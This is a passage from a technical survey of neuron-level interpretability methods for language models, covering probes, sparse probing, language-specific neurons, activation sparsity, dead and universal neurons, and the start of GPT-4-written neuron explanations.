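| C | 5, 3, 2.5, 0.5 | 6, 4, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.5 |

Neuron B separates the nouns perfectly, but A has the larger difference of means because its activations are larger overall. B ranks first by IoU at a threshold of 0.5 but last at a threshold of 2. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting each neuron's threshold at a percentile of its own activations.

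Neuron C looks useless for identifying nouns by itself, but a probe can identify all of them by subtracting C's activation from A's. The difference is exactly 2.5 on every noun and 0 on all other words. The probe then gives C as large a weight as A, so a large probe weight doesn't mean that the neuron itself responds to the concept.

### From the sentiment neuron to sparse probing

Probes led Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) to the best-known single unit in a language model, which tracks whether a review is positive or negative. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, which had no sentiment labels. The network's 4,096 units were entries of the state vector it carries along the text, not MLP neurons. The researchers then trained probes with an L1 penalty on labelled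 reviews, looked at which units contributed most, and noticed the sentiment unit.

A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, and a probe with all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. The other units therefore add little to this one. Radford and colleagues drew a slightly stronger conclusion, that almost all the sentiment information was in this unit. The other units could still contain the same information, and training a probe without the sentiment unit would test whether they do.

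The researchers also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the model generated text. The model wrote positive or negative reviews, although some of the negative ones contained positive sentences. This is evidence that the model uses the unit when generating text. However, a network trained only on product reviews is a favourable case, because sentiment influences so much of their wording.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used elastic-net probes to look for neurons associated with many grammatical and semantic labels in recurrent networks for translation and language modelling. The probe for a translation model predicted English parts of speech with 93.5% accuracy. To test the probes' ranking of neurons, they kept only some of the neurons and set the others to zero. They also trained new probes on only the kept neurons.

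| Neurons kept | Accuracy of the original probe | Accuracy of a new probe |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The top neurons do better in both tests, so the ranking is informative. But the new probe is 80.6% accurate even with the lowest-ranked neurons, so information about parts of speech is spread widely. As a baseline, giving every word its most frequent tag is 91.6% accurate, so a probe can get most of its accuracy from recognising the word.

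Information about some labels was concentrated in far fewer neurons than information about others. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that made up a quarter of a label's total probe weight, and found only a couple for months but several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives. The top ten words for one "month" neuron were nine months and "presidential". Another neuron was strongly positive on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative on past forms such as "misappropriated", so its positive and negative activations had different but related meanings.

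They also ablated neurons in the translation models, mainly using a ranking without labels that scores each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in a separately trained model. They measured the damage in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. Setting the top 50 neurons (2.5% of the total) to zero lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. Following the part-of-speech or semantic probes' rankings instead did less damage, so the neurons that best predicted a tag were not the ones translation depended on most.

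A probe with thousands of inputs can succeed by combining faint traces of a concept across many neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* therefore limited each probe to $k$ neurons, a method called sparse probing. With $k=1$, the probe must detect the concept from a single neuron. The study covered more than 100 features in seven models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Even a layer of 2,048 neurons has about 300 trillion possible groups of five, so the researchers first kept only neurons with a large difference of means. For small $k$, they then used an optimisation algorithm to find the provably best group among those. For larger $k$, they repeatedly retrained the probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights.

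Some individual neurons matched a label very closely. One activated on "return" only in code written in Go, and others responded to French. Ablating a French neuron in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the loss (the error in predicting the next token) on French text by 8% on average. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, ablating one raised it by only 0.2%, presumably because other neurons perform much of the same function.

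Labels for compound words gave a different result. The neurons that responded to "social security" also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data, as we would expect under superposition. A probe can also score better with three neurons than with one when there is no superposition. For example, a model could have one neuron each for living people, women and soccer players, and a probe for "living female soccer player" would need all three.

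The choice of examples without the concept can also mislead. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles caused fewer than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are rare in a random sample of text and so hardly affected the score. Similarly, a probe meant to find a neuron for politicians may find one for people in general if the other examples are random words, or one for anything political if they are only names of other people.

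Precision and recall help detect such mismatches. One neuron with high recall and low precision for passive verbs also responded to neighbouring prepositions, so its pattern was broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests a pattern narrower than the label. Researchers also have to check scores on new text, because among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will fit any set of labels by chance.

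### An entropy measure for language neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a score for labels with several values, in their case seven languages. For each neuron, they measure the share $p_k$ of tokens in language $k$ on which it is active. They divide these shares by their sum and compute the entropy of the result, a measure of how evenly a quantity is spread:

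$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of English tokens, 2% of French tokens and 2% of Chinese tokens. Dividing these shares by their sum, 0.44, gives normalised values of 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045. The entropy is $0.909 \times 0.095 + 2 \times 0.045 \times 3.09$, or about 0.37 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Equal rates in all three languages give the maximum, $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats. A neuron active on 40% of English tokens, 40% of French tokens and 2% of Chinese tokens has an entropy of 0.79 nats.

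Because of the division, a neuron with rates of 0.4%, 0.02% and 0.02% also scores 0.37, although it is almost never active. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron's activation rate in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all the rates they measured. In LLaMA-2 70B, an open model from Meta, this cut-off is 51.5%, which would exclude the example neuron, whose highest rate is 40%. From the remaining neurons, they select those with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of the total.

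They count a gated neuron as active whenever its gate value after Swish exceeds zero, that is, whenever $g$ is positive. This definition doesn't use the up sum $u$, so it ignores both the size and the sign of what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

A neuron can also score low while being active in more than one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that the method counts a neuron shared by several languages as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough. With seven languages, the maximum entropy is 1.95 nats, but a neuron equally active in two languages and silent in the others scores only 0.69. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the measure to programming languages and warns that the neurons selected depend heavily on the cut-offs.

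Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons in LLaMA-2 70B. They selected only 836 for English and about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other languages. Most of the selected neurons were near the beginning and end of the model. The second layer had about 7,000, while layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each. They suggest that early layers convert different languages into a shared representation and late layers convert it back into words.

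They then set each language's neurons to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. The table shows part of the results.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

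The selected neurons clearly matter more than random ones, and each language's score is lowest when its own set is removed. But the sets are not independent, since removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score almost as much as removing the French neurons did.

Tang and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, raising the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text. The share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%, while GPT-4's rating of the content rose only from 4.16 to 4.28.

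### Do language neurons help with tasks in other languages?

If these neurons contain a model's ability in a language, changing or training them might improve its performance in languages it handles poorly. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained the models on a task in English, then tested them in another language while setting that language's neurons to values typical for the language.

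On XNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, setting the language neurons to their average activation changed Llama's accuracy from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi, from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. On the question-answering test XQuAD, the same change cut the share of exactly correct Chinese answers from 56% to 10%. Training only the language neurons worked no better than training random ones. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons also contribute to the task, so overwriting them destroys information the model needs.

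They also argue that zero isn't a true "off" value, because setting neurons to zero made the models worse at predicting text but barely affected their task performance. Their XNLI results support this, but their XQuAD results fit it poorly, since setting the entropy-selected neurons to zero lowered Llama's share of exact answers from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese.

Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, tried to improve translation between Chinese and Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan, in nine models. In the MLP layers, they trained either neurons selected for low entropy or an equal number of random neurons. Training the selected neurons gave scores 0.29 BLEU points higher on average, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to 1.24. The interval includes zero, so this doesn't demonstrate an advantage, but nine models are too few to show that the two methods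 are equivalent. Every version also trained the attention layers, which may have produced most of the improvement and hidden a difference. Hsieh and Lian suggest that low entropy identifies neurons that mark which language is present, not those whose training improves translation, but their experiments neither confirm nor rule this out.

Even the damage from switching off language neurons seems to depend on the test. Le and Li (2026) tested LLaMA2-7B on multiple-choice questions in *CRANE*. Removing the English neurons selected by entropy changed the model's English score from 45.79% to 45.76%, while removing random neurons lowered it to 42.49%. Le and Li then selected neurons by tracing the model's output score back to the neurons that contributed to it. Removing their Vietnamese set lowered the Vietnamese score from 37.2% to 22.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.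 But it also lowered the English score to 35.2%, so these neurons are far from exclusive to Vietnamese.

These results may be consistent with those of Tang and colleagues, who measured the quality of written answers. A model may need few of the neurons it uses to write French when it only has to pick a multiple-choice answer. This would also explain why Mondal and colleagues found worse text prediction with little change on XNLI. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) adds that many of the neurons that move a representation from one language's region of the activation space to another's are not specific to a language. A search for language-specific neurons would miss them.

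Part of the problem may be the entropy measure, not the idea of language neurons. A neuron might have an activation of about 1 on every token in six languages and about 5 on every token in the seventh. Its entropy is the maximum because it is always active, yet a threshold of 3 would identify the seventh language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares whole distributions of activations instead. It measures the overlap between two languages as the area under both of their distribution curves, and selects a neuron if the languages split into two groups with little overlap between them.

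The researchers tested their selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by setting each neuron's activation to its average over the other languages. On Wikipedia text, this did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as the same change to entropy-selected neurons. The difference was greatest for English, where the entropy-selected neurons had no measurable effect and the researchers' neurons raised the loss by 1.47. Some of the researchers' English neurons operate in the negative range, which the entropy measure treats as inactive, although gate values after Swish are never strongly negative.

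Intervening on the neurons selected for Chinese alone did almost no damage. The method classed 93.3% of Chinese-related neurons as shared with other languages, and the largest group was shared with Japanese. This is stronger evidence that the model depends on neurons with distinctive activations, but the tests measure how well the model predicts text, not whether the new neurons would help on tasks.

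### Different concepts in different ranges

All these scores, except the comparison of whole distributions, assume that a concept makes a neuron more or less active, so they can miss a concept whose activations lie in the middle of the neuron's range. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue that one neuron can represent several concepts, each in a different range of activations. Their "neurons" are entries of the vector that a layer outputs, not hidden units of an MLP layer.

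Haider and colleagues recorded these entries on labelled texts, such as news articles about sports, business, technology and world events. For most entries, the activations for each topic roughly followed a bell curve. For entries that responded strongly to a topic, the curves had different centres. They assigned each concept the range within 2.5 standard deviations of its average activation, which contains almost 99% of a bell curve. To remove a concept, they set an entry to zero only when its value was in that concept's range.

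In GPT-2, they applied this to half the entries in the second-to-last layer, using a dataset of articles in 14 categories. Accuracy on the target category fell by 78 percentage points, compared with 81 when they set the same entries to zero on every text. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 1.5 points, compared with 15.4 with zeroing. In Llama-3.2-3B, on the news topics, both methods lowered target accuracy by 93 points, but accuracy on the other topics fell by 48 points with this method and 66 with zeroing.

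Some of this advantage follows from the design. The range covers nearly all the target's activations, so the damage to the target has to be similar, and the method can only leave more of the other activations unchanged. How many depends on the distance between the curves. If two curves have equal widths, 93% of the other concept's activations fall in the target's range when the centres are one standard deviation apart, and 31% when they are three apart. The heavy damage to other topics in Llama suggests that many of its ranges overlap strongly. The results also may not carry over to MLP neurons, whose activations are heavy-tailed.

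### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe, which is a classifier trained separately from the model, can extract a concept from the model's activations even if the model never uses that information. Antverg and Belinkov tested this in a multilingual version of BERT, treating each entry of a token's vector as a neuron. They compared three ways of ranking neurons for grammatical attributes such as number and gender. The first used the difference of means, the second used the weights of a linear probe, and the third used a Gaussian probe, which models the activations as bell curves and picks the most informative neurons one at a time.

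Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the model used the top-ranked neurons by modifying them and measuring how its predictions changed with respect to the attribute. Ranking by difference of means didn't give the highest probe accuracy, but it selected neurons that the model used more than those from the other two rankings. They concluded that the information a model contains and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

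They also criticised the usual test of a ranking, which is to train a probe on the top-ranked neurons and measure its accuracy, because the result depends on the quality of the probe as well as the ranking. In about half of their 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one type of probe did better with a random or even reversed ranking than another type did with its own best ranking. The Gaussian probe was often the most accurate, partly because it memorised which words have which label. They detected this by giving words random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising them.

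*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods for ranking neurons on three models related to BERT. In BERT, a probe using 30 random neurons was 81% accurate on parts of speech, and one using 100 random neurons was 92% accurate. A probe using the top 100 neurons from the best ranking reached 98%. Probe accuracy is therefore a weak test of whether a method has found the right neurons.

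The rankings overlapped only partly. In one comparison, the difference of means shared 66% of its top neurons with the elastic-net probe and 55% with the L1 probe. It shared at most 30% with IoU, although both work directly from activations and labels. The L2 probe shared at most 29% with any other method. Random selections shared less than 3%.

Fan and colleagues propose testing each method by how well it agrees with the others, reasoning that neurons chosen by several methods are more likely to be informative. The difference of means had the highest overall agreement with the other methods. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods can dominate the comparison, and that a new method would score badly if it found good neurons that the others had missed.

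Some disagreement between methods is harmless because they measure different things. If five neurons carry the same information, an L1 probe may select one of them, while an L2 probe may select all five. Neuron C in the made-up example is useful to a probe even though its average activation is the same for nouns and other words. Low agreement is more serious when a researcher wants a definitive list of the neurons for a concept, since the list depends on the method.

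Sparse probing answers part of the criticism. A probe with one or two inputs has little capacity to memorise labels, and when the selected group of neurons is provably the best, a poor ranking can't be the cause of a poor score. But the probe can leave out important neurons that duplicate the ones it has selected. It also doesn't show that the model uses the selected neurons, so *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* also reports ablating the French neurons.

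## Statistics of whole neuron populations without labels

Researchers can also study neurons without choosing a concept first. They compute the same few statistics for each neuron's column in the activation table, then look for neurons with unusual values or pairs with similar columns. This can reveal neurons that nobody thought to look for, such as ones that respond only to a token's position in the text. Researchers still have to examine these neurons to find out what they do.

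### Describing one column and comparing two

The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ describe where a neuron's values lie and how far they spread. If the variance is close to zero, the neuron adds nearly the same vector on every token and acts as a constant. Two further statistics describe the shape of the distribution:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{E[(a-\mu)^3]}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{E[(a-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

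Here $E$ is the average over all tokens. Skew is positive when the long tail is on the high side, and kurtosis is large when a few extreme values account for most of the variance. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, whatever its mean and variance. Researchers often compute these statistics on the pre-activation, the neuron's summed input before the activation function, because ReLU and GELU map negative inputs to zero or close to it.

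| Made-up neuron | Pre-activations | Mean | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Share above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 on 99% of tokens, 9 on 1% | −0.9 | 0.99 | 9.8 | 98 | 1% |
| B | Bell curve | −0.9 | 0.99 | 0 | 3 | 18% |
| C | −1 on half the tokens, 1 on the rest | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Neuron A looks like a detector for something rare, and C looks like a switch with two settings. B's bell curve doesn't suggest a particular function, since any sum of many small, unrelated contributions tends towards that shape. The mean and variance can't distinguish A from B. Even A's extreme kurtosis may have a trivial cause, such as the marker token at the start of every text.

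Correlation compares two neurons over the same tokens:

$$\rho = \frac{E[(a-\mu_a)(b-\mu_b)]}{\sigma_a \sigma_b}$$

Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere. If they share half of their firings, their correlation is 0.49. Two neurons that each fire on 50% of tokens and share half of their firings have a correlation of zero, because chance alone would produce that much overlap.

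### How rarely neurons fire in ReLU models

A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero whenever its input sum is negative, so it counts as active when its output is nonzero. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) measured how often neurons are active in T5, a text model from Google, and in ViT, an image model. In an untrained T5-Base, about 50% of activations were nonzero, because random weights produce positive and negative sums equally often. After training, the average was 2.7%, with individual layers between 1.1% and 12%. Having so few active neurons is called activation sparsity. Larger models were sparser, and many middle layers of a 32-layer T5 had less than 1% of their neurons active on a typical token. Widening the layers lowered the percentage of neurons that were active but raised their number.

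Li and colleagues counted how often each neuron in T5-Base's first layer fired on 409,600 tokens, to rule out that the 2.7% average came from a few neurons that were always active and others that never were. About 93.5% of the neurons fired on less than 10% of the tokens, and 99% fired on more than 1%. Every neuron fired at least once, but the least active one fired on only about 0.001% of the tokens, or roughly four times, and would probably have looked dead in a sample a tenth as large.

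ViT became sparse even when Li and colleagues trained it on randomly assigned labels or on images made of random pixels, so rare firing may not mean that each neuron detects something specific. In both cases, every layer had less than 10% of its activations above zero. When they combined random images with random labels and never repeated an example, some middle layers rose to between 10% and 20%, still far below the initial 50%.

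They suggest that the cause lies in the early steps of training. Suppose a layer's output is $\sum_j a_j v_j$, with random output vectors $v_j$ that average to zero and are unrelated to one another and to the target $y$. The expected derivative of the squared error with respect to a positive activation $a_i$ is then

$$E\Big[\Big\langle v_i,\ \sum_j a_j v_j - y \Big\rangle\Big] = a_i\,E\big[\lVert v_i\rVert^2\big] > 0$$

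At this stage an active neuron only adds noise, so training lowers its activation. The argument applies only to the start of training, because the output vectors soon become related to the targets. But it shows that a neuron can activate rarely without representing a meaningful concept.

### Dead, token-detecting and positional neurons in OPT

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded only whether each neuron was active. They studied Meta's OPT models, which have ReLU neurons and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Their texts included Wikipedia, Reddit posts, mathematics exercises, code and legal documents.

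They called a neuron dead if it never fired in a sample of more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were dead. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their living neurons fired less often. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, also found more dead neurons in early layers than in late ones in the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model. On their texts, 23.35% of neurons were dead in the first layer, 0.24% in the middle one and 0.14% in the last.

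Voita and colleagues think early layers mostly handle simple patterns, such as particular words, which are few enough for a large model to give some of them their own neurons. Later layers have to represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron is used more often.

They also acknowledge that some "dead" neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. If firings were independent, a neuron that fires on one token in 6.7 million would have a 5% chance of not firing in 20 million tokens. The same neuron could have fired about 27,000 times on OPT's 180 billion training tokens. The real uncertainty is larger because firings cluster in particular documents, and a corpus may contain no suitable documents.

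The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. Unlike the rest of the family, it applies layer normalisation after each attention and MLP layer instead of before. The absence of dead neurons in this model and in T5's first layer suggests that ReLU alone doesn't cause them.

To find neurons tied to particular tokens, Voita and colleagues used three conditions:

1. At most five different tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.
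2. From these, they keep only tokens on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time.
3. The tokens that remain must still account for at least 95% of the activations.

A neuron that passes fires on almost every occurrence of its tokens and on almost nothing else, regardless of context. The researchers ignored the first token of each text because many neurons activate mostly on it.

The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, roughly 0.2% of its 2.4 million, and smaller models had fewer. Most detectors responded to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. In the largest model, no layer had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but all layers together covered over 10,000, because each layer mostly detected tokens that the layers below had not. The researchers also looked for detectors of three-token sequences, allowing up to 50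 sequences per neuron. The number of sequences with a detector jumped at 30 billion parameters.

The output vectors of over 80% of the token detectors pointed away from the tokens that activate them. The "weather" neuron, for example, promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather". Voita and colleagues interpret this as a way to remove information about the current token, since the residual stream starts with that token and has to end with a prediction of the next one. Lowering the score of "weather" just after "weather" may also simply improve the prediction, because words rarely occur twice in a row.

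Some neurons fired only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever the text was. This led the researchers to measure the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the token's position:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \ln\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\ln\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

Here $f_p$ is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position $p$, $f$ is its overall activation frequency, and $T$ is 2,048, the length of each text. If position makes no difference, every $f_p$ equals $f$ and the score is zero. A neuron that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second scores 0.69. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if it scored above 0.05. A neuron that is always active on the first ten tokens and never afterwards scores only 0.03, so this cut-off excludes some neurons of the kind that prompted the search.

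In models smaller than 6.7 billion parameters, the most common positional neurons were "oscillatory", or active in several separate bands of positions. Ten of them in the second layer of the smallest model had the same pattern at evenly shifted positions, and together they covered the whole text. The larger models had no oscillatory neurons. Their positional neurons had broader patterns, such as being active only before a certain point. Voita and colleagues also trained a small model without any position information in its input, and it still developed positional neurons, though not oscillatory ones.

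These neurons are an exception to Geva and colleagues' view that MLP neurons match patterns in text and promote likely next tokens. They would also be hard to find from a list of top passages, since the passages may have nothing in common except the position of the token that activates the neuron.

### What counts as inactive in newer models

SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) calls the most widely used gated design, almost never gives an activation of exactly zero, so researchers have to decide what counts as active. The made-up gated neuron from earlier had activations of 5.28, −5.28, −0.72 and 0.72 on its four tokens, and its gate was positive only on the first two. Tang and colleagues and *Soft Reasoning* (2025) count a neuron as active when its gate is above zero, which makes this one active on tokens 1 and 2. If the activation itself must be above zero, the neuron is active on tokens 1 and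 4. If the activation only has to be more than 0.1 away from zero in either direction, the neuron is active on all four.

Singh and Sajjad called a neuron in a GELU or gated model dead if its activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on five datasets of questions, comments and reviews. They examined three layers of each model.

| Model | Type of neuron | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
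| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SwiGLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SwiGLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B and 7B | SwiGLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The gated models seem to have almost no dead neurons, partly because of how "dead" is defined. A GELU neuron whose input sums always lie between −1.4 and −0.3 has activations between −0.17 and −0.11, so it counts as alive, while a ReLU neuron with the same sums would be dead. Singh and Sajjad also took the values straight after the activation function, which in a gated model presumably means the gate's value before it is multiplied by $u$.

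A fixed threshold on the full product wouldn't solve the problem. If we multiply a gated neuron's $w_{\text{in}}$ by ten and divide its output vector by ten, the model computes the same thing, but every activation of that neuron is ten times as large.

Other studies use relative thresholds. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) add up a token's activations from largest to smallest until they reach a chosen share $p$ of the total absolute activation. They count the remaining neurons as inactive. If five neurons have activations of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, two are active when $p$ is 80% and three when it is 90%. To choose $p$, they removed the weak activations and checked how well the model still performed. By this measure, larger Gemma, Llama and Qwen models tended to be sparser, although the result varied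 between tasks.

In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) compared each neuron in Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model with GeGLU neurons, with others in its layer. They counted a neuron as dead if its typical activation was below 5% of the layer's median and its input weights received almost no training signal. By these criteria, about 5,630 of the model's 524,288 neurons were dead, nearly all in the first ten layers. They repeated the test on four datasets (two of web text, one of code and one of mathematics), and over 99% of the dead neurons were the same each time. Most of these neurons are therefore unlikely to specialise in one of these kinds of text, though a neuron that responds only to something absent from all four datasets would still look dead.

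In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the first layer's 8,192 neurons were dead. The developers of both models used Muon, an optimiser (a rule that turns training signals into weight changes). Dewulf and colleagues argue that Muon keeps giving small updates to neurons that already receive a weak signal, so those neurons never recover. In models they trained, evening out the size of the updates prevented neuron death. This is direct evidence that the optimiser can cause neuron death, but Muon doesn't explain the dead neurons in OPT, which predates it.

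Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which also complicates activation statistics. It replaces one large MLP layer with many small ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. A neuron that fires on 10% of the tokens its expert receives may therefore fire on only 0.3% of all tokens. An activation frequency means little unless the researcher states whether it covers all tokens or only those the expert receives.

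Most activations inside the chosen experts are also small. Plots in *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) show this for Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Execution*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined one expert from the first layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. On Wikipedia text, 54.85% of its activations were between −0.003 and 0.003. When the researchers counted only the largest 5% as active, 284 of the expert's 512 neurons were never active, while a few were active over 2,000 times. But their counts imply that this expert received only about 4,700 tokens, so a neuron that fires strongly on one token in 10,000 would probably have looked inactive.

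Small or negative values may still matter. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) studies neurons whose pre-activations are far from a bell curve in Wasserstein distance, the least average distance values must move to turn one distribution into the other. These neurons depart from the bell curve mostly on the negative side, so a researcher who treats every negative gate as "off" would discard the part of the distribution that makes them unusual.

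### Neurons that recur across training runs

If two models learn a similar neuron from different starting points, that neuron is less likely to be an accident of one training run. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for such neurons in five versions of GPT-2 medium that had the same design and training data but different random initial weights. They expected neurons found in all five to be more likely to have a single meaning.

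They ran every version on 100 million tokens. For each neuron $i$ in the first model, they found the neuron with the highest correlation in each of the other four. Some high correlations would occur even if single neurons had no special status, simply because the models contain similar information. To measure this, they replaced the neurons of each other model with random mixtures of the neurons in the same layer and again took the highest correlation, $\bar\rho$. The difference is the excess correlation:

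$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

They called a neuron universal if this exceeded 0.5. Only 1,253 of the model's 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. A neuron's best match was usually at a similar depth in the other model, and a neuron with a good match in one model generally had good matches in all of them.

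The threshold has no theoretical basis, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested other thresholds on five versions of GPT-2 small, comparing two models at a time on 5 million tokens. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.33% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% passed 0.5 and 2.41% passed 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, the share had been 4.74% a quarter of the way through training, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Universal neurons therefore form early and mostly persist, but their number depends largely on the threshold.

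Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons resemble neuron A in the table of made-up examples. Their pre-activations usually had a negative mean, high skew and very high kurtosis, so they were usually off and occasionally strongly active. They also had large weights, which training penalises, so they are presumably useful to the model. The other neurons typically had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like neuron B. Part of this contrast may come from using excess correlation to measure universality. A random mixture of many neurons has roughly a bell-curve distribution, so it can probably match neuron B more easily than neuron A, which would lower B's excess correlation.

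Up to this point the method needs no labels. To interpret the universal neurons, the researchers inspected many by hand and then ran several hundred automatic tests. Each test measured how much of a neuron's variance disappears when one separates the tokens that have some property, such as containing a digit, from those that don't. Several families emerged:

- **Unigram neurons**, the most common family, respond to one word or word fragment and are mostly in the first two layers. Among them are "alphabet" neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, which respond to the letter itself and more weakly to tokens that begin with it.
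- **Previous-token neurons** respond to the token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma. They are most common in layers 4 to 6.
- **Position neurons** resemble those in OPT and are concentrated in the first three layers.
- **Syntax neurons** respond to grammatical features such as negation, plurals or verb forms, and occur at all depths.
- **Semantic neurons** respond to topics or contexts, such as medical text or places in Japan.

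Skew and kurtosis also help classify neurons by their effect on the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues computed each output vector's effect on every token in the vocabulary. High kurtosis means the neuron strongly affects a small set of tokens and has little effect on most others. Positive skew indicates that the neuron promotes those tokens, and negative skew indicates that it suppresses them. One neuron, for example, promotes numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are probably years. Promoting neurons became more common from the middle of the network onwards, but suppressing neurons outnumbered them in the last layers. This pattern was nearly identical in all five models.

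The suppressing neurons fired more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. To explain this, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but uncertain, and correct for other neurons that promote it too strongly. A few neurons in late layers had large output vectors that barely changed the relative scores of the tokens. When the researchers raised the activation of one of them, the final layer normalisation shrank the rest of the residual stream, which made the prediction less confident.

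Gurnee and colleagues conclude from the small share of universal neurons that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of a network's behaviour. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the method tests only for one-to-one matches between models. If one model has a neuron for all legal text and another has separate neurons for contracts and court rulings, each of these neurons may be easy to understand and still fail the test. Different training runs could divide the same material in many such ways.

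A neuron can recur across models without researchers understanding it. They found many universal neurons that seemed to duplicate one another, including 105 that respond to the first token of a text, and they don't know why a model would have so many. Few of the apparent duplicates had nearly identical weights, so they may differ on rarer inputs, or they may make independent errors that average out.

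## Descriptions written and scored by language models

People can't read the texts that most strongly activate every neuron in a large model, so in May 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to both write and check the descriptions. Most later methods use some version of their design.

### Describing, simulating and comparing

The method has three steps.

1. **Explanation.** GPT-4 receives five of the passages that activate the neuron most. Each token comes with its activation, rescaled to a number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
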